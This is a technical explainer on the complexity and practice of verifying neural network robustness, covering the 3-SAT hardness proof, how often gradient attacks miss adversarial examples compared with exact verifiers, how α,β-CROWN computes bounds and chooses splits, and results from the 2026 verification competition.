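The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-complete, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each with three terms. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use this example, here with letters for the variables:

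(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − a. For each clause, add up its three terms and compute

ReLU(1 − sum).

If every input is 0 or 1, this is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. Summing over all clauses gives the number of false clauses.

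The inputs can also be fractions, and a fraction might satisfy the arithmetic without solving the puzzle. The network therefore needs a penalty for fractions. For each input x, it computes

½ − |x − ½|,

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value. The margin is the sum of all the clause results and all the penalties:

h = (sum of ReLU(1 − sum) over the clauses) + (sum of ½ − |x − ½| over the inputs).

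Neither part can be negative, so the margin is zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A counterexample is therefore a solution to the puzzle. In the example, setting B and D to true and A and C to false solves the puzzle, and the corresponding input, (0, 1, 0, 1), has a margin of 0. If all four variables are false, the first clause fails and the margin is 1. This construction follows a version by Sälzer and Lange that has a single hidden layer. The example uses 11 ReLUs, two for each of the four variables and one for each of the three clauses.

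Anyone with a fast verifier could now solve 3-SAT quickly by building this network and running the verifier on it.

The problem is still hard without the tie at zero, which also made input splitting fail. Suppose each clause has three different variables and the puzzle has no solution. If we round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, some clause is false. If its three inputs were at distances d₁, d₂ and d₃ from their rounded values, the clause contributes at least 1 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃ to the margin, and the penalties contribute at least d₁ + d₂ + d₃. The margin is therefore at least 1 everywhere, whereas the smallest margin is 0 if the puzzle has a solution. If we subtract ½ from the margin, the network either has a counterexample with a margin of −½ or is robust with a margin of at least ½, and telling these two cases apart is still as hard as 3-SAT. An estimate of m\* accurate to within 0.4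 would be enough to solve the puzzle.

One gap in the original proof concerned the fractions. Katz and colleagues had used a different test, which was meant to accept only inputs very close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepts every input from 0 to 1. The other gap was in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. The obvious evidence for "yes" is the counterexample itself, but its coordinates might have too many digits to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which records which ReLUs are on. Given that pattern, a linear program finds a counterexample that matches it in polynomial time.

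### What the result rules out and what it allows

Unless P = NP, no complete verifier is fast on every network, and every fast attack misses counterexamples on some networks. A fast attack that always found a counterexample when one existed would solve the same problem as a complete verifier, so it could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

Proofs are also likely to be harder than counterexamples, which are short and easy to check. Sälzer and Lange point out that claims about all inputs are complete for co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" has evidence that is quick to check. If every robust network had a short proof of robustness, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which most computer scientists also doubt. Some robust networks therefore probably have no short proof in any format.

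Simpler networks don't generally avoid the problem. Sälzer and Lange proved that it remains NP-hard in each of these cases:

- The network has only one hidden layer and one output.
- Every neuron has at most two inputs with non-zero weights.
- All weights and constants come from a set of three numbers: one negative, one positive and zero.

Nearly every network in practical use is at least this complicated. Sälzer and Lange doubt that anyone will find a useful class of networks for which the problem is easy. They did find one easy case, in which the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the network grows. A verifier can then try every activation pattern, but with a limit of 300 there are still far too many to try.

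These results concern the worst case, so they don't exclude a method that is fast on most networks people care about, or an incomplete verifier that is always fast. Trained networks like ACAS Xu differ greatly from 3-SAT problems built to be difficult. Reluplex solved 166 of 171 problems on the ACAS Xu networks, even though they have 300 ReLUs each.

The reduction is also useful for testing verifiers. The logic puzzles on which SobolBox made many of its mistakes are random 3-SAT problems translated into networks in much this way. Ladner and colleagues describe puzzles with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. The puzzles' answers are known in advance, so any wrong result reveals a bug in the verifier.

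### From days to two minutes

ACAS Xu is still part of the annual verification competition. The organisers use properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per problem, to fit the whole set into six hours. Better hardware accounts for some of this change, since entrants can choose a machine with a graphics processor or 64 virtual processor cores.

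On modest hardware, the problems are not all easy. Swisa and Katz ran Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on 170 problems from properties 1 to 4. Each run had a single processor, 2 gigabytes of memory and one hour. They compared four rules for choosing which ReLU to split next:

| Rule | Counterexamples | Proofs | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from earlier runs | 42 | 105 | 23 |
| BaBSR: estimates how much each split would improve the bounds | 41 | 104 | 25 |
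| Polarity: prefers ReLUs whose input range is balanced around zero | 40 | 103 | 27 |
| Pseudo-Impact: tracks the effect of earlier splits on each ReLU | 23 | 84 | 63 |

The best rule decided 147 of the 170 problems, or 86%, and the worst decided 107. The best rule also decided 96% of 2,970 robustness claims for small boxes around random inputs of one network.

A verifier can save more time when it answers several related questions about one network. Katz and colleagues suggested finding the largest safe box around a point by repeatedly shrinking the box after a counterexample and enlarging it after a proof. If a combination of on and off states is impossible in a large box, it is also impossible in any box inside it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes a version of Marabou that stores such combinations, which made it up to 1.9 times faster.

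Some of the older competition problems have become too easy to separate the best tools. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University therefore proposed a benchmark called Relusplitter, which takes existing problems, including some from ACAS Xu, and makes them harder without changing what the network computes. It replaces stable neurons with unstable ones. Suppose a neuron's input z is always between 1 and 5, so that the ReLU is always on and simply returns z. We can write the same value as

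z = 3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z).

Both new ReLUs are unstable, since z can be above or below 3. The two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same counterexamples, but a verifier has more cases to check in the second.

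## Attacks and exact answers compared on the same digit and image classifiers

Measuring how often a failed attack has missed a counterexample requires running an exact method on the same inputs. Several groups have done this for small classifiers of digits and photographs. The attacks missed almost no counterexamples on some of these networks, but how many they missed on others is still unknown because the exact method ran out of time.

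### The smallest change that fools a network

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much farther an attack's counterexamples are from the original image than the closest ones that exist. For each of ten MNIST digits, they looked for the smallest change that would make a network classify it as each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 tasks. The network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and classified 97% of ordinary digits correctly.

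The researchers used one of the attacks that Carlini and Wagner had developed against defensive distillation. It tries to make the change as small as possible instead of searching a box of fixed size. The exact method was Reluplex, the verifier used on the aircraft networks. Starting from the attack's distance, the researchers ran Reluplex repeatedly, shrinking the box after a counterexample and enlarging it after a proof. Each run halved the remaining range, and they stopped when it was narrower than 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. From a distance of 0.042, this takes at most six runs.

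They did this for an ordinary network and for a copy adversarially trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. They measured change both as the largest change to any one pixel and as the sum of the changes to all pixels. The distances below are averages over the tasks that Reluplex finished.

| Network | Measure of change | Tasks finished | Attack's distance | Smallest distance | Average gap |
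|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Largest | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | Largest | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | Sum | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | Sum | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The third row is best ignored because only six of its tasks finished. In the other rows, the attack came within about 12% of the best possible result.

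A gap like this changes the answer to a robustness question only for some values of ε. If the nearest counterexample is at distance 0.038 and the attack finds one at 0.042, the attack is misleading when ε is between those two numbers and right for every other ε. The number of images an attack misjudges therefore depends on how many have their nearest counterexample just inside the box.

The average also hides some large misses. In many tasks the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the gap ranged from 21% to 47%. Carlini and colleagues looked at the worst cases and found that gradient descent had started off in the wrong direction and settled in a poor local minimum. When they moved the starting point slightly towards the true nearest counterexample, gradient descent found it. Random moves didn't help much, so more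 restarts would probably have left most of the gap in place. (Of course, an attacker who doesn't already know the answer can't choose the helpful move.)

A better attack can close part of such a gap. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, searched the network's linear regions directly and beat the Carlini–Wagner attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%. This comparison was between two attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remained.

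The unfinished tasks are a bigger problem for the 12% figure. On the ordinary network, Reluplex timed out on 52 of the 90 tasks for the largest-change measure. The attack's average distance on those 52 was about 0.078, nearly twice its average on the finished tasks. The gap for the ordinary network therefore comes mostly from images with a nearby counterexample, and it could be larger or smaller for the other images.

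The same experiment also tested adversarial training. Reluplex finished 35 tasks on both networks, and the average smallest distance to a counterexample rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose by a similar factor, from 0.042 to 0.18. The attack alone could not rule out that the training had only hidden nearby counterexamples, as defensive distillation had done, but Reluplex ruled this out for these 35 tasks. It also showed that the training had reduced the smallest distance in seven of them, by about 13%.

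### A yes-or-no variable for each ReLU

Reluplex was slow even on a network of this size. Another exact approach translates the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Companies have spent decades improving general software for such problems because they are common in scheduling and logistics.

Bunel and colleagues set out the translation, which they take from Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake. Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU and y its output, and suppose we know that z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

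y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the third condition makes y at most 0, so y = 0, and the second condition then allows only z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the fourth condition makes y at most z, so y = z, and the first condition then allows only z ≥ 0. The four conditions therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, and a indicates whether it is on or off.

The solver first lets a take any value from 0 to 1, fractions included, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The third and fourth conditions then combine into

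y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the sloping side of the triangle relaxation. From there the solver uses branch and bound, trying a = 0 and a = 1 separately for one ReLU at a time.

The formula also shows why l and u need to be close to the true range of z. Bunel and colleagues have a small example that we can rewrite as a margin. Two inputs each lie between −2 and 2, s is their sum, and

h = 5 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s).

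Since s lies between −4 and 4, the lowest margin is 1. With l = −4 and u = 4 for both ReLUs, the relaxation limits their outputs to at most (s + 4)/2 and (4 − s)/2. These bounds add up to 4 for every s, so the margin is at least 1, which proves the claim without any splitting.

Now suppose we only know that both ReLU inputs lie between −10 and 10. These ranges are correct but looser, so the limits on the two outputs add up to 10 and the bound on the margin drops to −5. Splitting one ReLU raises the bound to −2, and the solver has to split the other as well to bring it back to 1. In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, loose ranges can require so many splits that an otherwise easy proof becomes impractical.

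Tight ranges also reduce the number of yes-or-no variables, because only unstable ReLUs need one and a range that is too wide can make a stable ReLU look unstable.

### Exact error rates for whole test sets

Tjeng and Tedrake, with Kai Xiao, applied this encoding to all 10,000 MNIST test images in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first posted in 2017. For one network, trained to be easier to verify, they determined whether each image could be misclassified under a perturbation of at most ε = 0.1. The exact error, which includes images misclassified without any attack, was 4.38%. PGD had found an error of 4.11%, and the best earlier proof method could only guarantee that the error was at most 5.82%. PGD had therefore missed 27 vulnerable images, and the earlier method had failed to verify 144 images that were in fact robust.

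In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) later gave the exact answer for photographs, using two of the largest CIFAR-10 networks from that study. They first ran a set of strong attacks, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the images the attacks had failed to break.

One of the two networks classifies 6,086 of the 10,000 test images correctly. At ε = 2/255, the attacks found adversarial examples for 1,071 of these, and the verifier proved the other 5,015 robust. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore 50.15%, and the attacks succeeded on every image that had an adversarial example. On the other network, at ε = 8/255, the attacks found adversarial examples for 463 images, the verifier proved 2,243 robust, and one remained undecided.

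These are the attacks' best results in the comparison. But the second network classifies only 27% of ordinary photographs correctly, so few people would want to use it.

### Branch and bound used as an attack

Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in networks where many images remain unresolved. They chose six more, with 10,000 test images for each. Networks A and B classify MNIST digits, and the others classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran AutoAttack and two versions of PGD on each network. Each version of PGD used 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, far more than an ordinary evaluation. The table counts only images that the network classifies correctly.

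| Network | Training | ε | Proved robust | Broken by the three attacks | Undecided | Broken later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adversarial | 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 |
| B | Adversarial | 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 |
| C | Adversarial | 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 |
| D | Adversarial | 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 |
| E | Adversarial | 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 |
| F | Ordinary | 2/255 | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 |
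| G | For provability | 2/255 | 5,015 | 1,071 | 0 | – |
| H | For provability | 8/255 | 2,243 | 463 | 1 | – |

(The training of one of the CIFAR-10 networks listed as adversarial also included a term for provability.)

The last column comes from a new attack, BaB-Attack, which searches through activation patterns instead of moving an input along a gradient. It works roughly like this:

1. Run PGD from many starting points and keep the near misses, meaning the inputs where the margin is still positive but very small.
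2. Split eight ReLUs at once, which gives 2⁸ = 256 regions, and compute a lower bound on the margin in each.
3. Discard every region with a positive bound. Choose some of the others at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and split them again.
4. Pass the most promising regions to a mixed-integer solver. Many ReLUs are already fixed there, so the solver has a much smaller problem than the original.
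5. Meanwhile, start from a near miss and keep its activation pattern, except for the ReLUs on which the near misses disagree. Let the solver find the best setting for those.

Zhang and colleagues found that running PGD again from the near misses didn't help, because PGD or something stronger had already improved them as far as it could. Step 5 helped because a solver can jump to a neighbouring linear region even when the margin rises on the way there. On network B, steps 2 to 4 found 6 counterexamples, and adding step 5 raised this to 31.

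A verifier can use the same regions and bounds as BaB-Attack, but it tends to work on the region with the worst bound, so its search tree grows wide and shallow. BaB-Attack goes deep into a few regions and leaves the rest unexamined. Returning to the skipped regions could make it complete, but this would usually take far too long, so the researchers didn't pursue it.

Across networks A to F, 3,200 images were undecided. With a limit of one hour per image, BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 of them, and a mixed-integer solver working on the whole problem found counterexamples for 56. Depending on the network, BaB-Attack's successes took between 36 seconds and just under three minutes on average, while the solver's took between about one minute and 37 minutes. Zhang and colleagues also tried six other attacks that search the input space. The best, Square Attack with extra steps, found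 counterexamples for seven images.

The other 3,112 images stayed undecided. But the 88 successes show that two rounds of half a million PGD steps, followed by AutoAttack, can miss counterexamples in networks not trained to hide them.

### How large is the miss rate?

The table limits how often the three attacks could have missed an existing counterexample. On networks A to F, they found counterexamples for 13,430 images, and at least 88 more images had one. The attacks therefore missed at least 0.65% of the images that have counterexamples. If every undecided image also has one, they missed 3,200 out of 16,630, or 19%.

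The range is much narrower for network A, where the attacks missed between 1.3% and 2.9% of the breakable images. For network F, it runs from 0.6% to 22%. I suspect the true figure is nearer the low end for most of these networks because an hour of searching per image found so little, though a failed search doesn't prove that an image can't be broken.

Network A was correct on 82.18% of the test images under the three attacks. BaB-Attack lowered this to 81.98%, and the verifier had proved 81.71% robust, so the true robust accuracy is known to within about a quarter of a percentage point. On network F, BaB-Attack broke 26 more images, lowering accuracy from 21.07% to 20.81%. This barely narrows the range in which F's true robust accuracy could lie, because its verified accuracy is only 9%.

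Even where BaB-Attack found no counterexample, it usually reached a lower margin than the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues plotted these margins for A, B, E and F and saw this pattern in all four. So the lowest margin a strong attack finds is often noticeably higher than the true minimum.

### Networks from 2026

More recent comparisons use larger networks and usually set AutoAttack against a verifier with a time limit. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and Melis and colleagues both used adversarially trained teachers to help train seven-layer networks whose robustness could be proved. Some of these networks classify TinyImageNet or ImageNet64, two sets of shrunken photographs with many more classes than CIFAR-10. De Palma's figures are averages over six networks trained the same way.

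| Images | ε | Source | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Verified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Melis and colleagues | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Melis and colleagues | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | De Palma | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | De Palma | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 |
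| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | De Palma | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.69 |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | De Palma | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.23 |

In the first row, two of the 10,000 images remain undecided, so AutoAttack's figure for that network is almost exact.

In the CIFAR-10 rows at 2/255, De Palma's networks do better under attack, and the network trained by Melis and colleagues does better under verification. The true robust accuracy is between 64.43% and 70.62% for the first and between 65.08% and 68.39% for the second. These ranges overlap, so we can't say which method produces the more robust networks.

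De Palma ran a verifier on the teachers themselves, which had only adversarial training, using the first 500 test images for each and up to 600 seconds per image. The CIFAR-10 teacher for ε = 2/255 kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack on the full test set, but the verifier proved robustness on only six of the 500 images (1.2%). It proved robustness on none for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255 or the ImageNet64 teacher. For the TinyImageNet teacher at 1/255, it proved robustness on 17.4% of the 500 images, while accuracy under attack was 34.17%.

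Adversarial training doesn't always produce networks that are this hard to verify. On Zhang and colleagues' networks C, D and E, also at 2/255, the verifier proved the network robust on between 83% and 97% of the images that had withstood the three attacks. This is probably largely because those networks have four layers with weights instead of seven, though their training also differed. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that PGD-trained networks often do well under complete verifiers, while common incomplete verifiers fail to prove robustness on some of the same inputs.

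### Which networks does this evidence cover?

There is good reason to trust strong attacks when the network is small, trained for provability, and tested at a similar ε to a network whose exact robustness is already known. On such networks, AutoAttack or a long run of PGD has failed to find existing adversarial examples for between zero and a few dozen images in 10,000. A researcher can reasonably use an attack for daily measurements on these networks and run the verifier once at the end.

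For small adversarially trained networks, the evidence is still fairly encouraging, but it gets weaker as the share of undecided images grows. Network A had almost no undecided images. Network E had 914, more than a sixth of the images that had withstood the attacks.

Attacks probably have a higher miss rate on the undecided images than on the decided ones, so the rate measured on the decided images should not be applied to the rest. An image counts as decided if an attack breaks it or a verifier proves it robust, and both tend to happen on images where the answer is clear. A counterexample in a very small region is hard for either to find, so such images end up undecided, as happened with most of the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench when verifiers were first run on them.

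Large networks have no exact answers to compare attacks with. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs, plain PGD usually comes within 1% of the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, the set of attacks RobustBench uses. But these attacks may all miss the same counterexamples, since three of the four in AutoAttack also follow gradients. On a network with fewer than 100 neurons, Carlini and colleagues saw gradient descent move away from the nearest counterexample, which they could detect only because Reluplex had found that counterexample.

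## What complete verification costs: α,β-CROWN and the 2026 competition

Most of the exact answers for photographs in the last section came from the verifier α,β-CROWN, which left many other images undecided because it ran out of time. A team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops the verifier, which won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2024 and again in 2026. Its running times are therefore a reasonable guide to how long a proof takes today.

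α,β-CROWN begins with an attack, because a counterexample settles the claim at once. If the attack fails, the verifier turns to branch and bound. The version of branch and bound described earlier solves a linear program for every region, which is slow and hard to run on a graphics processor (GPU). α,β-CROWN replaces nearly all of these linear programs with matrix multiplications.

### Bounds carried backwards through the layers

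The method starts at the output, where the margin is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs. It replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line, which lies above the ReLU's graph if the ReLU's weight in the sum is negative and below it if the weight is positive. This gives a lower bound on the margin in terms of the ReLUs' inputs, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The method repeats this backwards, layer by layer, until the bound depends only on the network's inputs. It then finds the bound's lowest value over the box by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the bound lower.

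We can do this by hand for the earlier one-input network with c = 4, whose margin is

h = 0.5 − 4r₁ + 8r₂ − 4r₃.

The left and right neurons, r₁ and r₃, lower the margin, so they get the sloping side of the triangle relaxation: 0.2(x + 1) and 0.1(x + 1). The middle neuron raises the margin and needs a line below its graph. Any line αz works, where z is the neuron's input and the slope α is between 0 and 1. Putting the three lines into the formula gives

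h ≥ 0.5 − 1.2(x + 1) + 8α(x − 0.7).

The result depends on α:

| Slope α | Where the bound is lowest | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 1 | −1.9 |
| 0.15 | the same for every x | −1.54 |
| 0.5 | x = −1 | −6.3 |
| 1 | x = −1 | −13.1 |

All four bounds are valid, and the verifier uses gradient ascent to search for the highest, moving α in small steps in the direction that raises the bound. PGD also follows gradients, but a poor search does much less harm here. If gradient ascent stops at a bad slope, the lower bound is weaker than it could have been but still valid.

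The best slope gives −1.54, the same value as the linear program. Xu and colleagues explain that the two methods match in general when they use the same ranges for the neurons' inputs. In a deeper network, α,β-CROWN can do better than the linear program because it also tunes the slopes used to compute those ranges, whereas the linear program takes the ranges as given.

### Keeping the conditions of a split

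When the verifier splits the middle neuron, one half is the case where the neuron is off, so x ≤ 0.7. With one input, the verifier could handle this by shortening the interval. With 3,072 inputs, the condition that a neuron is off usually cuts diagonally through the box, so the remaining region is no longer a box and we can't read off its lowest point.

The multiplier β solves this problem. The verifier keeps the whole box and adds the condition to the bound. In this half the right neuron is off too, and r₁ is at most (x + 1)/17, so

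h ≥ 0.5 − (4/17)(x + 1) + β(x − 0.7),

with β zero or positive. Wherever x ≤ 0.7, the added term is zero or negative, so the bound remains valid there. With β = 0, the lowest value over the whole interval is about 0.03. With β = 4/17 it is 0.1, the true minimum. The same number, 4/17, appeared in the certificate for this half, so tuning β amounts to searching for a certificate.

Bounds that ignore these conditions can also fail to rule out an impossible split, as in the earlier example with the left neuron off and the middle one on. Either the β terms or a linear program can detect the contradiction and make the search complete again. Linear programs are slow, so Xu and colleagues use them only when necessary.

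α,β-CROWN can also add cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real input satisfies but that some points in the relaxation violate. In the one-input network, the middle neuron's input is always 0.1 below the left neuron's and 0.1 above the right neuron's. This gives two cuts:

r₁ ≤ r₂ + 0.1 and r₃ ≤ r₂.

Putting both into the formula for the margin gives h ≥ 0.5 − 4(r₂ + 0.1) + 8r₂ − 4r₂ = 0.1, which proves the claim without any split. We found these cuts easily because all three neurons depend on the same x. In a large network, useful cuts are harder to find, and with every added cut, each bound takes more computation. One of the verifier's methods derives cuts from branches that the search has already closed. In 2025 the team added a step called Clip-and-Verify, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as tightening the ranges in earlier layers and removing the parts of regions that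 need no further search.

Because the bounds need only matrix arithmetic, a GPU can compute them for many regions together. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) puts the number at tens of thousands. On a single GPU, Xu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 30 times over a basic search with linear programs, and up to three times over the best complete verifiers of the time. If every region needs splitting, a verifier that is 30 times faster gets only about five levels deeper in the same time, because each further level of the tree doubles the number of regions.

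### Which neuron to split

Choosing the right neuron to split can reduce runtime more than faster hardware. If the verifier splits a neuron that has no effect on the bound, both halves need the same proof as before, and the remaining work doubles. A bad choice near the top of the tree adds the most work because it duplicates everything below it.

A neuron with a narrower input range can be the better one to split, although choosing the widest range is a natural rule. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives an example with two neurons that affect the output equally. Neuron A's input lies between −2 and 18, and neuron B's between −4 and 4. The relaxed network seems to violate the claim at a point where A's input is 8 and B's is 0. There the relaxation lets A output 9 instead of 8, an error of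 1, and lets B output 2 instead of 0, an error of 2. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much error at the point that blocks the proof, although its range is less than half as wide.

Their method finds this point with almost no extra computation, because the backward pass has already produced a linear function of the inputs, and the lowest point of that function in the box is the apparent counterexample. The verifier then runs the real network at that point. If the real margin is positive, the point is not a counterexample, and the method searches for the neurons whose relaxation errors made it look like one.

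Another approach is to try several splits before choosing one. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, select a few promising neurons, simulate a split on each, simulate a second split below it, and then compare the results. In one version the score counts how many other neurons become fixed as on or off. If a split fixes a neurons in one half and b in the other, its score is

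ab / (a + b + 1).

A split that fixes nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores 2.3. Balanced splits score higher because a half with few fixed neurons is nearly as hard as the original problem. Simulating splits takes a lot of compute, so the verifiers do it only near the top of the tree. Adding this lookahead to Marabou and α,β-CROWN let them solve up to 57% more problems.

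With good choices, the trees are far smaller than the number of activation patterns. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded α,β-CROWN's search trees for five small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and reported sizes between 163 and 2,535. They also noticed that the lower bound nearly always rises from one split to the next, so a verifier can split several ReLUs at once and skip computing the bounds in between. This cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

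The order in which the verifier visits the regions also matters, but mainly when the claim is false. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) describe a verifier that starts with the regions most likely to contain a counterexample. They report speed-ups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, with the largest benefit on false claims. A true claim has no counterexample, so the verifier has to close every region whatever the order.

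### The 2026 competition

The competition offers the widest comparison of verifiers on the same problems. Its 2026 edition had 13 tools, and the main ("regular") track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. A benchmark entered this track if at least half the participants voted for it. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the four highest-scoring tools and for SuperSimple, which finished ninth:

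| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Decided | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (93.8%) | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92.1%) | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79.4%) | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78.2%) | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46.0%) | 665.3 |

(The counts leave out answers that the organisers judged incorrect. Vibecheck is a new tool that two researchers wrote with an AI coding model.)

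Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs PGD, then computes backward bounds, then tunes the slopes α. It never splits a problem, so its verifier is incomplete. On these problems it found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the extra work in a complete verifier therefore goes into proofs, at least on this set.

The older problems have become much easier. Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. α,β-CROWN solved many of the problems in about two seconds each.

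It would be a mistake to conclude from the table that a complete verifier can settle 94% of robustness questions. The results vary greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Problems | Decided by α,β-CROWN | Decided by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| Malware detection | 150 | 150 | 149 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 186 | 92 |
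| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 160 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 200 | 177 | 35 |
| Networks trained to be provable | 60 | 38 | 11 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 0 |

safeNLP alone supplies almost a third of all the problems. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91% and SuperSimple's to 32%. The official score avoids this problem by giving the best tool on each benchmark 100 points, whether the benchmark has 12 problems or 1,080.

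Researchers also choose many of the problems for their difficulty. The vision transformer benchmark leaves out every image on which PGD found a counterexample or a simple backward bound was enough for a proof. SuperSimple adds only the tuning of the slopes α to these two methods, and that didn't decide any of the remaining claims. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also leave out images with easy proofs, and SuperSimple proved nothing on either. An ordinary test set would include these easy cases, so SuperSimple would do much better on it.

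Other choices make the problems easier than those in practice. Most of the networks are small, and a benchmark's time limits should add up to no more than six hours, so proposers have reason to avoid problems that need a day each. The teams also supply their verifiers' settings and propose many of the benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24. This is acceptable in a competition meant to compare tools, but neither 46% nor 94% is an estimate for networks in general.

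The traffic-sign benchmark is an extreme case. Its networks round most of their weights and internal values to +1 or −1, and the allowed change in colour values ranges from 1 to 15 steps. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 claims, and no tool proved any of them. We don't know whether any of the other nine is true.

### Thousands of timeouts on networks trained to be provable

Certified training reduces the computation a proof needs by training the network so that its bounds are tight. It computes a bound over the whole box, usually with interval arithmetic, and adjusts the weights to improve that bound, whereas adversarial training corrects the network only at the points an attack finds. After certified training, bounds that take little computation are close to the true values, so the verifier needs fewer splits.

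Interval arithmetic overestimates what an attacker can do, so this training also penalises networks that are robust but have loose bounds. The network gives up some ordinary accuracy to satisfy it. A method called MTL-IBP softens this by mixing two losses:

loss = (1 − w) × (loss at an adversarial example) + w × (worst-case loss from interval bounds).

A small w favours accuracy, and a large w favours easy proofs.

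Kaulen trained six networks with this method for a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, using two seven-layer designs, one wider than the other. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the timeouts to the proved images, which gives the highest value the true robust accuracy could have.

| Images and ε | Design | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | Highest possible |
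|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

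Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, even though the networks had been trained in a way meant to make proofs easy. At 1,000 seconds each, those timeouts took about 832 hours of computing, or nearly five weeks on one machine.

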